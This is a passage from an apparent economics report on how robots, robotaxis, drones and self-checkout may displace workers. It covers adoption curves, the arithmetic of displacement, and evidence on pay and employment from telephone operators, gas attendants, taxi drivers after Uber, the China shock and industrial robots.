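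Svanberg and colleagues estimated such costs for 414 tasks that rely on sight. Only 23 percent of the pay for these tasks went to work that an individual firm could profitably automate. The share would rise to 88 percent if one system could do each task for the whole American economy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) updates the model and finds a wider gap. An individual firm could profitably automate work that accounts for 10.8 percent of the relevant wages, mostly through partial automation, in which people handle the cases the machine gets wrong. When all firms share a system, the figure is 99.6 percent. The two models use different methods, so the change from 23 to 10.8 percent does not mean that automation became less attractive.

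These estimates help explain why Amazon and Waymo lead, since each can run the same software in thousands of machines. A small warehouse has to wait until a supplier sells it a system that others have already paid to develop. But the models include the cost of image-recognition software and leave out hardware such as arms, wheels and charging stations. Each additional robot adds hardware costs even when it shares software with the others, so these costs will slow adoption of the machines in this report more than the models imply.

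Svanberg and colleagues also estimated how quickly falling costs would spread automation. If system costs fell by 50 percent a year, tasks accounting for half the pay for vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be less than half in 2042. Even in the faster case, automation would replace 6 to 8 percent of vision work a year at its peak, less than the 11 percent of private-sector jobs that American employers already eliminated in a normal year. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose AI models could speed this up by removing the need to train a separate system for each task.

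### From break-even to adoption

A firm may have good reasons to delay buying a machine that already costs less than a worker, such as a falling price. In the stowing example, if the price fell by 20 percent a year, a company that waited a year would save $60,000 on each $300,000 robot. At its 2025 performance, each robot saves about $44,500 a year after upkeep, so waiting would be better. If the robots reached the target speed and error rate, each would save about $137,600 a year, and buying at once would be better.

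Firms also tend to replace equipment when it wears out or when they renovate. If a supermarket chain renovates each store every eight years and changes its checkouts only then, it installs new machines in only an eighth of its stores each year, even if they would pay for themselves in every store. Amazon needs construction crews as well as robots to convert its warehouses.

Governments can also delay adoption. China paused robotaxi permits, and McKinney, Texas, rejected a Zipline site. Customers may refuse to use the machines, as many grocery shoppers still do with self-checkout.

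Because these obstacles last longer for some firms and places than for others, adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = S / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s is the machine's share at time t, S is the highest share it will reach, r is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the time at which it reaches half of S. If S is 100 percent, the ratio of machine-served units to human-served units grows by the same percentage every year.

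### When might half of rides be driverless?

If each driver gives 80 rides a week, the official job count works out to about 16.3 million rides a week. Waymo's 3 percent share is about one driverless ride for every 32 with a human driver. That ratio has to double five times to reach 1:1, when half of rides would be driverless. While Waymo's share is this low, the ratio doubles about as fast as the number of Waymo rides.

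The official job count leaves out many part-time drivers, so the table also gives dates for a market three times as large, which would take between six and seven doublings to reach. The table treats "early 2026" as February.

| Growth continues as in | Time for Waymo's rides to double | Half driverless, 16.3 million rides a week | Half driverless, 49 million rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 5 months | 2028 | 2029 |
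| April 2025 to November 2026 | 19 months | 2034 | 2037 |
| Early 2026 to November 2026 | 28 months | 2038 | 2042 |

Changing the assumed growth rate moves the date by ten years or more, while tripling the market moves it by one to four years. The earliest date looks unrealistic. At 133 rides per car per week, serving half of the smaller market would take about 61,000 cars, 20 times Waymo's fleet in spring 2026. Waymo would have to add more than 2,000 cars every month to reach that number by the end of 2028. Tesla, Zoox and other companies will provide some of the rides, which could make all the dates earlier.

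The 2034 date also depends on the maximum share of rides that robotaxis can serve. If storms, rural areas or local bans cap that share at 60 percent, the date moves to 2037. If the cap is below 50 percent, there is no such date, because robotaxis never reach half of rides.

Self-checkout shows how such a forecast can go wrong. Its share of American grocery transactions rose from 18 percent in 2018 to about 30 percent in 2021. A logistic curve fitted to those two figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, would have put the share at half by about 2025. The latest figure is one-third. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* predicts that automation will come in two phases, a burst in tasks where it already pays and then a slower spread as costs fall. Self-checkout seems to have roughly followed that path, though the pandemic may explain part of the burst.

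### How growing demand hides displacement

The number of workers in an occupation follows from a simple identity:

employment = demand × labor per unit

If rides increase by 5 percent while drivers' work per ride falls by 3 percent, driver employment rises by about 2 percent even though displacement is already under way.

In a hypothetical example, a region needs 100,000 full-time drivers to provide all its rides, and demand for rides grows by 5 percent a year. The ratio of driverless rides to rides with a driver starts at 1 to 64 and doubles every two years.

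| Year | Drivers needed without robotaxis | Driverless share | Drivers employed | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 98,500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 121,600 | 5.9% | 114,400 | 7,200 |
| 8 | 147,700 | 20.0% | 118,200 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 162,900 | 33.3% | 108,600 | 54,300 |
| 12 | 179,600 | 50.0% | 89,800 | 89,800 |
| 14 | 198,000 | 66.7% | 66,000 | 132,000 |

In year 8, the region has 20 percent more drivers than at the start, although robotaxis do the work of 29,500 people. The number of drivers alone therefore doesn't show any harm from robotaxis at that point. Over the next six years, 44 percent of the driving jobs disappear. The table leaves out the support staff that robotaxis need.

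Employment starts to fall when the machines' share exceeds g / r, where g is the yearly growth of demand and r is the speed of the adoption curve. If the ratio of the machine share to the human share doubles every two years, r is about 0.35. With demand growing 5 percent a year, the threshold is then 0.05 / 0.35, or 14 percent, which the region reaches shortly before year 7. Faster adoption lowers the threshold and also means the region reaches it sooner.

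If rides in the United States grow by 5 percent a year and Waymo doubles every 19 months, the threshold is about 11 percent. Robotaxis would reach it around the end of 2029 in the smaller of the two markets above. If Waymo doubled only every 28 months, national driving work would keep growing until about 2033. In San Francisco, where robotaxis already have a much larger share, driving work could start shrinking far sooner or may already have done so.

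Drones are further from reducing jobs, since they make only about 0.13 percent of American instant deliveries. If drone deliveries doubled every year, each one replaced a courier's trip, and total deliveries grew by 5 percent a year, couriers' work would still increase nationally for about six years. It could shrink much earlier around Dallas.

The same arithmetic applies to Amazon's plan. To double sales over eight years with the same number of people, Amazon has to reduce labor per item by about 8 percent a year. If labor per item fell that fast but sales grew by only 5 percent a year, its American workforce would shrink by almost 4 percent, or about 45,000 people, each year. A slowdown in online shopping could therefore lead Amazon to cut jobs instead of only avoiding new hiring, even without any improvement in the robots.

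Supermarket cashiers probably now lose more work through falling demand, as shopping moves online, than through less labor per sale.

### When quitting can absorb the decline

Cashier jobs are projected to decline by about 20,000 a year, which employers could achieve by leaving about 4 percent of openings unfilled. Employment could fall much faster without layoffs, because the 521,300 yearly openings equal about 17 percent of cashier jobs. If employers stopped hiring cashiers and workers kept leaving at that rate, the number of cashiers would fall by half in less than four years. In general, employers can avoid layoffs as long as employment falls more slowly than workers leave.

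That condition is harder to meet than it looks from the national figures. A company that closes a site can't wait for people to quit, and the workers who quit may not be at the stores with the new machines. People also quit less when other jobs are scarce. Between years 10 and 14 of the robotaxi example, employment falls by about 12 percent a year. If those workers were employees and 17 percent left each year, their employer would still have to hire. If fear of unemployment cut departures to 8 percent, the employer would have to lay off about 4 percent of its staff each year.

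When employers cut jobs by not replacing workers who quit, current workers keep their jobs, but job seekers, such as teenagers looking for a first job or parents returning to work, have fewer openings. Most job seekers would hardly notice a 4 percent drop in cashier openings. But if cashier employment fell by 5 percent a year, employers would leave about 155,000 openings, or 30 percent of the total, unfilled without announcing any layoffs.

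App drivers and couriers have less of this protection because platforms usually let new people join. When one driver quits, a newcomer may take the same rides, so departures raise the remaining drivers' earnings only if fewer people sign up.

### What past forecasts got wrong

In a 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as at risk. Combined employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment. The bureau had projected 7.8 percent, but its projections for individual occupations had large errors.

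| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Laborers and freight, stock and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Stockers and order fillers | +7.2% | +10.6% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Cashiers | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The bureau greatly underestimated how many people would be needed to move goods, probably because online shopping grew faster than robots reduced the work per parcel. It also underestimated the two steepest declines, in programming and telemarketing jobs. Handel attributes most of the decline in programming to offshoring, and most of the decline in telemarketing to caller ID and "do not call" lists.

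Handel found little support for the idea that job losses were accelerating in these occupations, but newer figures weaken that conclusion for cashiers. His review cited projections that cashier employment would fall from 3,600,900 in 2019 to 3,335,500 in 2029, but it had already fallen to 3,106,300 by 2025. Cashier jobs therefore declined by about 82,000 a year, four times the rate the bureau now projects for the next decade. The pandemic and online shopping probably explain much of the decline. The yearly loss was still equivalent to only about 16 percent of the openings now projected, so employers could have managed most of it without layoffs. Employment of heavy truck drivers instead grew, reaching 2,221,200 in 2025, well above the 2,060,500 projected for 2029.

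The best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at risk of computerization. Many readers took this to mean that nearly half of jobs would disappear within a decade or two. Losing that many over two decades would require the average occupation to shrink by about 27 percent per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank by at least 25 percent per decade, and they accounted for 9 percent of jobs. Total employment has grown since 2013.

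Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might be able to do, not how many jobs employers would cut. They judged a sample of occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend those judgments to all 702. *Behind the headline number* criticizes this step for relying on subjective decisions that whole occupations were automatable. A cashier's job counted as at risk even though a store might automate only the scanning. The timing of job losses depends mainly on how much the machines cost, how long firms take to buy them, and whether demand grows, and the estimate left out all three.

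When Frey and Osborne revisited their work in 2023, Frey still expected the technical obstacles they had identified to limit automation, barring major breakthroughs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*. He thought automation would come first in places such as warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) describe how newer robots and AI models have since reduced those obstacles. Touch-sensitive warehouse robots and robotaxis on ordinary streets are two examples, so an old list of things machines can't do is no longer a safe guide.

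Robotaxi companies made the opposite mistake and promised too much. In 2016 nuTonomy, a startup testing self-driving taxis in Singapore, planned to have a driverless fleet there by 2018. The same year, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

A taxi that needs a person on board for 1 percent of its trips needs one on every trip if no one can predict which trips those will be. In the break-even formula, L therefore stays at a full driver's wage until the car can handle nearly everything, then falls sharply. Driverless service looked close at the time because test cars could already handle most traffic, but the last few improvements took years and saved no labor until they were complete.

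The forecasts of adoption were further off than the forecasts of the invention. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, two years after nuTonomy's date. If Waymo's rides keep doubling every 19 months, most American rides will become driverless in 2034 at the earliest, 13 years after Zimmer's date for Lyft.

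## What earlier changes did to pay: telephone operators, gas station attendants and taxi drivers

Most cashiers, warehouse workers and drivers will keep working for years while the machines spread, so what happens to their pay matters as much as how many jobs disappear. There is little direct evidence on pay yet. Self-checkout has spread so gradually that its effect on pay is hard to isolate, and the data on drivers' earnings in robotaxi cities are ambiguous. Economists can learn more from older changes that have run their course. Dial telephones replaced operators, self-service pumps took over part of gas station attendants' work, and Uber brought taxi drivers many new competitors. Those competitors were people, but they took passengers from taxi drivers much as robotaxis could now.

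### How displacement changes pay

If a machine takes over part of a job, employers want fewer workers at the current wage. More people then compete for each remaining position, so employers can fill it for less. The usual supply-and-demand formula gives the size of the fall:

change in pay = −D / (a + b)

D is the percentage by which demand for workers falls at the old wage. The supply elasticity, a, is the percentage of workers who leave the job when pay falls by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, b, is the percentage by which employers increase their staff when pay falls by 1 percent. A pay cut of p percent reduces the number of people who want the work by a × p percent and leaves the number employers want D − b × p percent below its original level. The two reductions are equal when p = D / (a + b).

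Suppose demand for workers falls by 10 percent, the elasticity of labor supply (a) is 2 and the elasticity of labor demand (b) is 0.5. Pay then falls by 4 percent and employment by 8 percent. If workers have few alternatives and a is only 0.5, pay falls by 10 percent and employment by 5 percent. These elasticities are assumptions, but in general, workers lose less pay when some of them can easily leave. Where workers already earn the minimum wage, pay can't fall, so employers cut jobs or hours by the full 10 percent.

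Displaced workers can also reduce pay in similar jobs by applying for them. The formula is the same, except that D is now the percentage increase in people who want the job. If a tenth of American cashiers, about 310,000 people, looked for work as hand laborers and material movers, the number of people who want those jobs would rise by 4.5 percent. With elasticities of 2 and 0.5, pay in those jobs would fall by 1.8 percent.

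Pay can rise if the remaining tasks are worth more to the employer. For example, the robotics technicians at Amazon's Shreveport warehouse earn more than pickers. But the people who get the better-paid work may not be those who did the old job.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators used to connect each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. With dial service, the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the telephone exchange, connecting the call without an operator. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. In 1920 about 2 percent of American working women were operators, close to the share of today's workers who are cashiers. Most were young, and as many as 40 percent left each year.

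AT&T, which ran most of the network, converted cities to dial service one at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to compare 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. It focuses on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held most of the jobs. After a switch, the number of them working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

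This displacement did not show in the national count of operators. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920. By 1940, 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials, but demand for calls had grown so much that the industry employed 153,000. The young group's share of operators, however, fell from 69 to 28 percent because the remaining work required more experience.

To find out what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Many women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods, in cities with and without a switch. The table shows the effect of a switch on operators up to ten years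 later.

| Age at the start | Chance of still being a telephone operator | Chance of working at all | Typical pay of their occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 points | −4 points | −6% |
| 21–25 | −7 points | −3 points (could be chance) | −6% |
| 26 and over | −14 points | −7 points | −4% |

Older operators were the most likely to have stayed in the job if the switch had not happened, and about half of the older operators it displaced stopped working. Younger women more often found other work, but in lower-paid occupations. The last column probably understates the loss because it uses each occupation's median pay, so an operator who started again as a junior clerk is counted as earning the same as a clerk with ten years' experience.

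A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. About 40 percent of them had jobs, and the switch changed that share by only an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so it is unlikely, but still possible, that none of them were replaced.

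The new jobs were mostly in restaurants and offices. For every 100 operator jobs lost, there were about 54 more restaurant jobs and 34 more jobs for typists and secretaries. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent. There was no clear fall for women aged 21 to 25. Because a census counts everyone in a city, these figures include women the telephone companies would otherwise have hired.

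Feigenbaum and Gross think employment recovered because other employers found new uses for the available workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone service doesn't explain the recovery, since telephone companies usually raised their rates when they introduced dialing. Dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. For customers, it was close to a so-so technology. Where the Great Depression was most severe, however, young women's employment fell after a switch to dialing, so the recovery depended on a reasonably healthy economy.

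There is no good measure of what happened to wages. The census did not record wages until 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women earned less in cities with dial service, but their data can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The switch to dial eliminated about 2 percent of young women's jobs. By the formula, that would reduce their pay by 0.8 percent if a is 2 and by 2 percent if a is 0.5, a drop too small for these data to detect.

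### Gas station attendants

Self-service spread through American gas stations much faster than self-checkout has spread through supermarkets. The share of stations offering it rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 80 percent by 1997. New Jersey and Oregon had banned it around 1950, as had a few towns, generally to protect public safety and jobs. From 1977 to 1992, fewer than 5 percent of pumps were self-service in places with bans, compared with 70 percent elsewhere (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017, *Customer-Employee Substitution*).

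Basker and colleagues used the places that banned self-service only to study how self-service spread, although those places also seem an obvious comparison group for measuring its effect on attendants. To estimate how much labor self-service saved, they compared stations that sold different amounts of self-service and full-service gasoline. They used census records covering roughly a third of the country's stations in each census year, and adjusted for factors such as convenience stores, repair shops and ownership.

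A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed an estimated four attendants with full service and three with self-service. The reduction was only a quarter because customers couldn't yet pay at the pump, so someone still had to take their money. Differences between stations that the census didn't record, such as opening hours, may have affected the estimate.

Customers who pumped their own gas paid less. In 1982 full service cost about 7 percent more, or 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars. Basker and colleagues estimate that converting a typical pump to self-service saved $1,680 a year in labor, or less than 2 cents a gallon. They suggest that stations charged full-service customers extra because those customers cared less about price. Supermarkets usually charge the same at self-checkout as at a cashier's lane, so shoppers benefit directly only if it saves them time.

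Basker and colleagues measured labor, not pay. By the formula, a 25 percent fall in demand would reduce attendants' pay by 10 percent if a is 2 and b is 0.5. That estimate is probably too high, because pumping gas took little training and attendants could move to many other jobs. If a were 10 and b stayed at 0.5, pay would fall by about 2.4 percent. The minimum wage would have limited the fall further.

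Gas stations with more self-service were also more likely to have a convenience store, which needed a cashier. Some people who would once have pumped gas may therefore have become cashiers, a job that self-checkout now threatens.

Researchers could still use the bans to study pay, for instance by comparing wages at stations on either side of New Jersey's border. An analysis published by the Cato Institute estimated that Oregon's decision to allow self-service in rural counties lowered gasoline prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. The same method could show how the decision affected station employees' wages.

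### Taxi drivers after Uber

Uber made it much easier to start driving for money. The taxi and limousine industry had just over 200,000 businesses without employees in 2013, nearly all of them individual drivers. By 2019 it had more than 1.3 million, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024).

*Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) uses tax records to follow self-employed drivers who were already working in 2009 and 2010. Uber reached different cities in different years, so the study compares drivers in places where it had arrived with those in places where it had not. It also separates cities that capped the number of taxis from those that did not. "Low earners" in the table made less than $12,000 from driving in 2010, after expenses, as did about half the drivers. The figures are estimated effects four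 years after Uber arrived.

| | No cap on taxis | Cap on taxis, except New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners' chance of leaving that year | +6.6 points | about +4.4 points | about +1.3 points |
| Low earners' yearly earnings, if they stayed | −$600 | no loss | slightly higher |
| High earners' yearly earnings, if they stayed | −$1,200 | about −$400 | slightly higher |

High earners were no more likely to leave after Uber arrived. In cities without a cap, they lost $1,200, almost 7 percent of their earnings. Low earners lost $600, which was at least 5 percent of their earnings and 10 percent for someone who had made $6,000. Few of the drivers who left found other jobs. Those who stayed may also have worked more. Using drivers' expenses as a rough guide, Abraham and colleagues estimate that those in cities without a cap drove about 80 more miles a week. If so, their hourly earnings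 fell by more than their yearly earnings.

The caps limited the number of taxis but not the number of Uber cars, and Uber attracted at least as many new drivers in capped cities. Abraham and colleagues consider one possible reason why taxi drivers in those cities lost less, which is that more passengers there couldn't find a taxi, so Uber created more new business. Another possible reason is that the owners of taxi licenses took part of the loss. Licenses are scarce and valuable in capped cities, and many drivers rent one, so drivers lose less if the rent falls along with business. License prices in the Chinese city of Qingdao halved as ride-hailing grew.

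New York is a better guide to what happens when a city restricts newcomers, because it also regulated Uber's drivers. They needed a taxi commission license, which required a 24-hour course, an exam, a drug test and a medical examination, and their cars needed commercial licenses. These rules may be why taxi drivers there did not lose income, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single, unusual city.

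An earlier Oxford University study, *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017), found a larger loss. It also used the different dates of Uber's arrival, but with survey data. It found that the hourly earnings of taxi drivers on a payroll fell, while their number, if anything, grew. The Oxford Martin School (2017) put the average fall in earnings at 10 percent and the increase in self-employed drivers at almost 50 percent. Fortune (2017) reported a fall in earnings of "as much as 10%". The version published in 2018 again found a decline of about 10 percent, and the result held in a comparison with bus, tractor and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect.

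A 10 percent fall in hourly pay and a 7 percent fall in yearly earnings could both be right if drivers worked about 3 percent longer. But the two studies mostly describe different people. Abraham and colleagues point out that in 2010 the industry had about 42,000 drivers on payrolls and 163,000 who were self-employed, and that more than half of all drivers on payrolls worked in other industries. Their estimate is the better one for self-employed drivers, partly because it uses tax records, which are more reliable than survey answers.

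The Oxford figures also show why the number of new drivers is a poor guide to the pressure on pay. If b is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in pay creates room for only 5 percent more work, not 50 percent. Uber must have attracted many new passengers, or the new drivers must have worked very little, and probably both. In the tax data, people who started driving in 2016 made an average of only $2,110 after expenses that year, and three-quarters of them also had a paid job. Established drivers had averaged $12,290 in 2011. If each new driver did a sixth as much work, 50 percent more drivers would mean only about 8 percent more driving.

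### Which of today's workers are in a similar position?

In both the telephone and taxi cases, the people already doing the job lost more than those who came later. Machines eliminated most local operator jobs, so how much an operator lost depended on what work she could find next. Taxi driving jobs remained after Uber arrived, but they paid less. Drivers who earned little from taxi driving were more likely to quit, while those who depended on it mostly stayed and earned less. For newcomers, Uber was an extra source of income, and people who had just lost a job became much more likely to try driving once Uber was available.

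Amazon's adoption of warehouse robots most resembles the switch to dial telephones. In both cases, one very large employer converts its sites one by one and can rely on high turnover to reduce its staff. If Amazon avoids layoffs, most of the loss will fall on future applicants, and the telephone case suggests that many of them would find other work, some of it at lower pay. But employment recovered after the switch to dial at a time when offices were hiring more and more young women, and it did not recover where the economy was weak. People who would have worked in warehouses may have no comparable source of new jobs. Current workers should fare better than the operators did, because Amazon expects its converted Stone Mountain building to need about a third less labor per item, whereas most local operator jobs disappeared.

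Self-checkout is most like the self-service gas pump, since the customer does the work and an employee stays nearby to supervise. The comparison suggests that self-checkout will reduce cashiers' pay only slightly, because people can move between cashier work and many similar jobs. It is less useful for predicting how many jobs will disappear, because full service almost vanished except where self-service was banned, while about 60 percent of grocery transactions still go through cashiers' lanes. Drivers had a discount as an incentive to switch, and filling a tank is the same simple task every time, unlike scanning a cart of groceries.

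Like Uber, robotaxis compete with existing drivers for passengers. Part-time drivers will probably leave first, as low-earning taxi drivers did when Uber arrived, and full-time drivers will probably earn less. But for the same number of lost rides, robotaxis could reduce pay more than Uber did. When fares fall, some Uber drivers stop driving, which leaves more passengers for the rest, but a robotaxi company has little reason to take cars it has already bought off the road. The example Waymo car costs $1.70 per passenger mile, or about $1.15 without the cost of the vehicle. Once the company owns the car, it is better off running it than parking it at any fare above about $1.15. Drivers who lose work to robotaxis also can't join the competitor, as many taxi drivers could with Uber, except for the few who get depot jobs.

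Delivery drones could put couriers under the same kind of pressure, and the gap between full cost and running cost is even wider. At the example drone site, a delivery costs $3.89 on a day with 400 orders, but each extra flight adds only $1. A company with idle drones could therefore charge far less than the $5.37 per task that Seattle's couriers used to receive, even before its site had enough orders to cover its costs.

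## How the losses compare with the offshoring of manufacturing

Telephone operators, gas station attendants and taxi drivers worked in services that stayed in town after their jobs changed. When Americans began buying more goods made in China, many factories closed, and the production left along with the jobs. Economists have studied those losses in detail, which makes them a useful comparison for automation. The studies measure imports, so they cover both offshoring, in which an American company moves its own production abroad, and competition from Chinese manufacturers.

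### How economists measured the China shock

Between 1991 and 2007, yearly US imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion in constant dollars. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. These trends don't show how many jobs the imports eliminated, because factories were also automating. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) therefore compared 722 local labor markets, each a group of counties that people commute within. Areas that made furniture, toys or clothing faced far more Chinese competition than areas that made other things.

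They divided the growth in imports among areas according to where Americans made the same products:

exposure = sum over industries of (area's share of the industry's US jobs × growth in imports) / workers in the area

Suppose an area has 10 percent of the country's furniture jobs and 50,000 workers in all. If furniture imports grow by $1 billion, the area's exposure is $2,000 per worker.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of a product, which helps American factories too and hides some of the harm. To isolate the import growth that came from China's rising competitiveness, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used Chinese exports of the same products to eight other rich countries. They also found little sign that the areas that later faced the most competition were already losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

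Each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. If the furniture area has 70,000 working-age people, it would lose about 830 factory jobs. Nationally, Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute the loss of about 1.53 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, and 21 percent of the decline in manufacturing's share, to China's growing competitiveness. Counting all the growth in Chinese imports, whatever its cause, would raise the 21 percent to 44 percent.

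The losses extended beyond manufacturing. Between 2000 and 2007, the employment rate fell by 0.8 percentage points more in a highly exposed area (at the 75th percentile) than in a lightly exposed one (at the 25th), and weekly earnings fell by 0.8 percent more. Payments for unemployment, disability and income assistance rose. Disability insurance payments increased by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, then the main federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade.

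### From factories to the whole economy

A closed factory stops buying parts, and its former workers spend less in local shops. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) added these effects in stages to their estimate of job losses.

| Jobs lost to Chinese imports, 1999–2011 | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| In the industries that compete with the imports | 560,000 | 47,000 |
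| In manufacturing, including suppliers | 985,000 | 82,000 |
| In the whole economy, including suppliers | 1.98 million | 165,000 |
| In the whole economy, estimated from local areas | 2.4 million | 200,000 |

The first three rows compare industries across the country. The second adds the effect of lost orders on suppliers within manufacturing, and the third adds the effect on suppliers outside it, such as mines that sell most of their output to factories. All three leave out the effect of lower spending. The last row compares local areas, so it includes the effect of lower local spending and any new jobs that displaced workers found nearby, but leaves out suppliers in other areas. Acemoglu and colleagues expected other local industries to grow as workers became available, but they found no reliable sign of this through 2011.

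The local estimate may overstate the national loss. If imports eliminate 1,000 jobs in one area and a different industry replaces 500 of them in another, comparing the two areas shows a gap of 1,500 jobs, although the country lost only 500. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that industries elsewhere may have expanded in this way. The industry estimates have a similar weakness, because growth in unaffected industries widens the gap between them and the affected ones.

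### Places recovered, but many workers did not

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Employment in the areas exposed to import competition began to recover after about 2009 and had risen by 2 percentage points by 2019, according to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*. The new jobs were mostly in services such as retail, restaurants, hotels, health care and schools, which pay less than the same worker would typically earn in other industries.

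Former factory workers got few of these jobs. The recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Workers who had been in manufacturing at the start did not, on average, make up their losses. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or move to lower-paid jobs, and less likely to take a job in another area. Those without a college education and those with low earnings did worst.

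An area can therefore gain jobs while the share of its adults who work falls. A town with 1,000 adults, 700 of them employed, might lose 100 factory jobs and gain 120 service jobs, leaving 720 people employed. If newcomers and people who decide to stay bring the adult population to 1,150, the employment rate falls from 70 to 63 percent.

These findings also mean that a study of local employment, such as the one that found other jobs replaced those of telephone operators, is weak evidence of whether the displaced workers recovered. To learn whether warehouse workers and cashiers recover, researchers would need to follow the same people for ten years or more.

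### Cheaper inputs, exports and lower prices

Imports from China also helped some American employers. A manufacturer could buy cheaper parts, lower its prices and hire more people. This happened in Japan, where areas whose industries imported more from China gained jobs, partly because many of those imports were parts and materials. The evidence for such job gains is much weaker in the United States. When Autor, Dorn and Hanson subtracted imported parts and materials from their measure of exposure, they got similar results. Acemoglu and colleagues looked at industries whose suppliers faced Chinese competition and found effects that were too imprecise to tell whether they were good or bad.

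Exports offset more of the losses in some countries than in others. Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China as it grew, and they lost fewer manufacturing jobs. US exports to China rose from $10 billion in 1992 to only $57 billion in 2007, a sixth of US imports from China. Subtracting exports from imports did not change the main US result much.

The strongest objection is that consumers gained from lower prices. Autor and colleagues cite several studies that found such gains and say these may have offset some of the lost earnings. Autor, Dorn and Hanson also compare these benefits with the costs to exposed areas in *The China shock*. Lower prices matter for whether the country gained overall, but they don't reduce the number of factory jobs lost. They also reached shoppers everywhere, while the lost earnings fell on far fewer people. The objection is weaker for self-checkout, because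 the example store could cut a $100 grocery bill by only 54 cents.

### What factory robots did

Industrial robots are more like the machines that now compete with service workers than imports are. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used a method much like the one for the China shock. They measured how many robots each of 19 industries added and how much each local area depended on those industries. To separate technological progress from events in the United States, they used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the US in robotics.

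Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot per thousand workers. In a typical area, this reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. Employment also fell in construction, retail and personal services, probably because factory workers had less to spend.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate smaller losses for the whole country, of 0.2 percentage points in employment (about 3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42 percent in wages. They reason that other areas gain from cheaper goods and that owners across the country receive part of the profits. These national figures depend on their economic model as well as on the data. The 2017 version of their paper put the employment loss at 0.18 to 0.34 points. For the 194 million Americans aged 16 to 64 in 2007, a loss of 0.2 points is about 390,000 jobs,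 or 28,000 a year.

The national adjustment cuts the local effect of robots roughly in half. A similar adjustment may not fit the China shock, but if it did, the estimate of 2.4 million jobs lost would fall to about 1.2 million. This possible difference is a good reason not to treat the local estimate as a precise national total.

Other studies of robots found smaller or positive effects. Graetz and Michaels compared industries in several countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skill workers. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) also describes a study by Koch and colleagues in which robots led to net job creation at Spanish manufacturers. Total employment could still fall, because firms that buy robots may take orders from competitors that then shrink. Local studies capture job losses at competitors in the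 same area, but not at those elsewhere.

Giuntella and colleagues followed workers in China through household surveys from 2010 to 2016. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between cities and years, employment was 7 percent lower and hourly earnings 8 percent lower. People who kept their jobs worked 8 percent more hours, so their yearly earnings hardly changed. The losses fell mainly on less educated workers and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. Older workers retired earlier, while younger ones were more likely to take technical training.

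Similarly, San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers earned less per hour and worked longer hours in 2025. In both cases, people gave up free time to keep their income, so yearly or monthly earnings don't reflect the loss.

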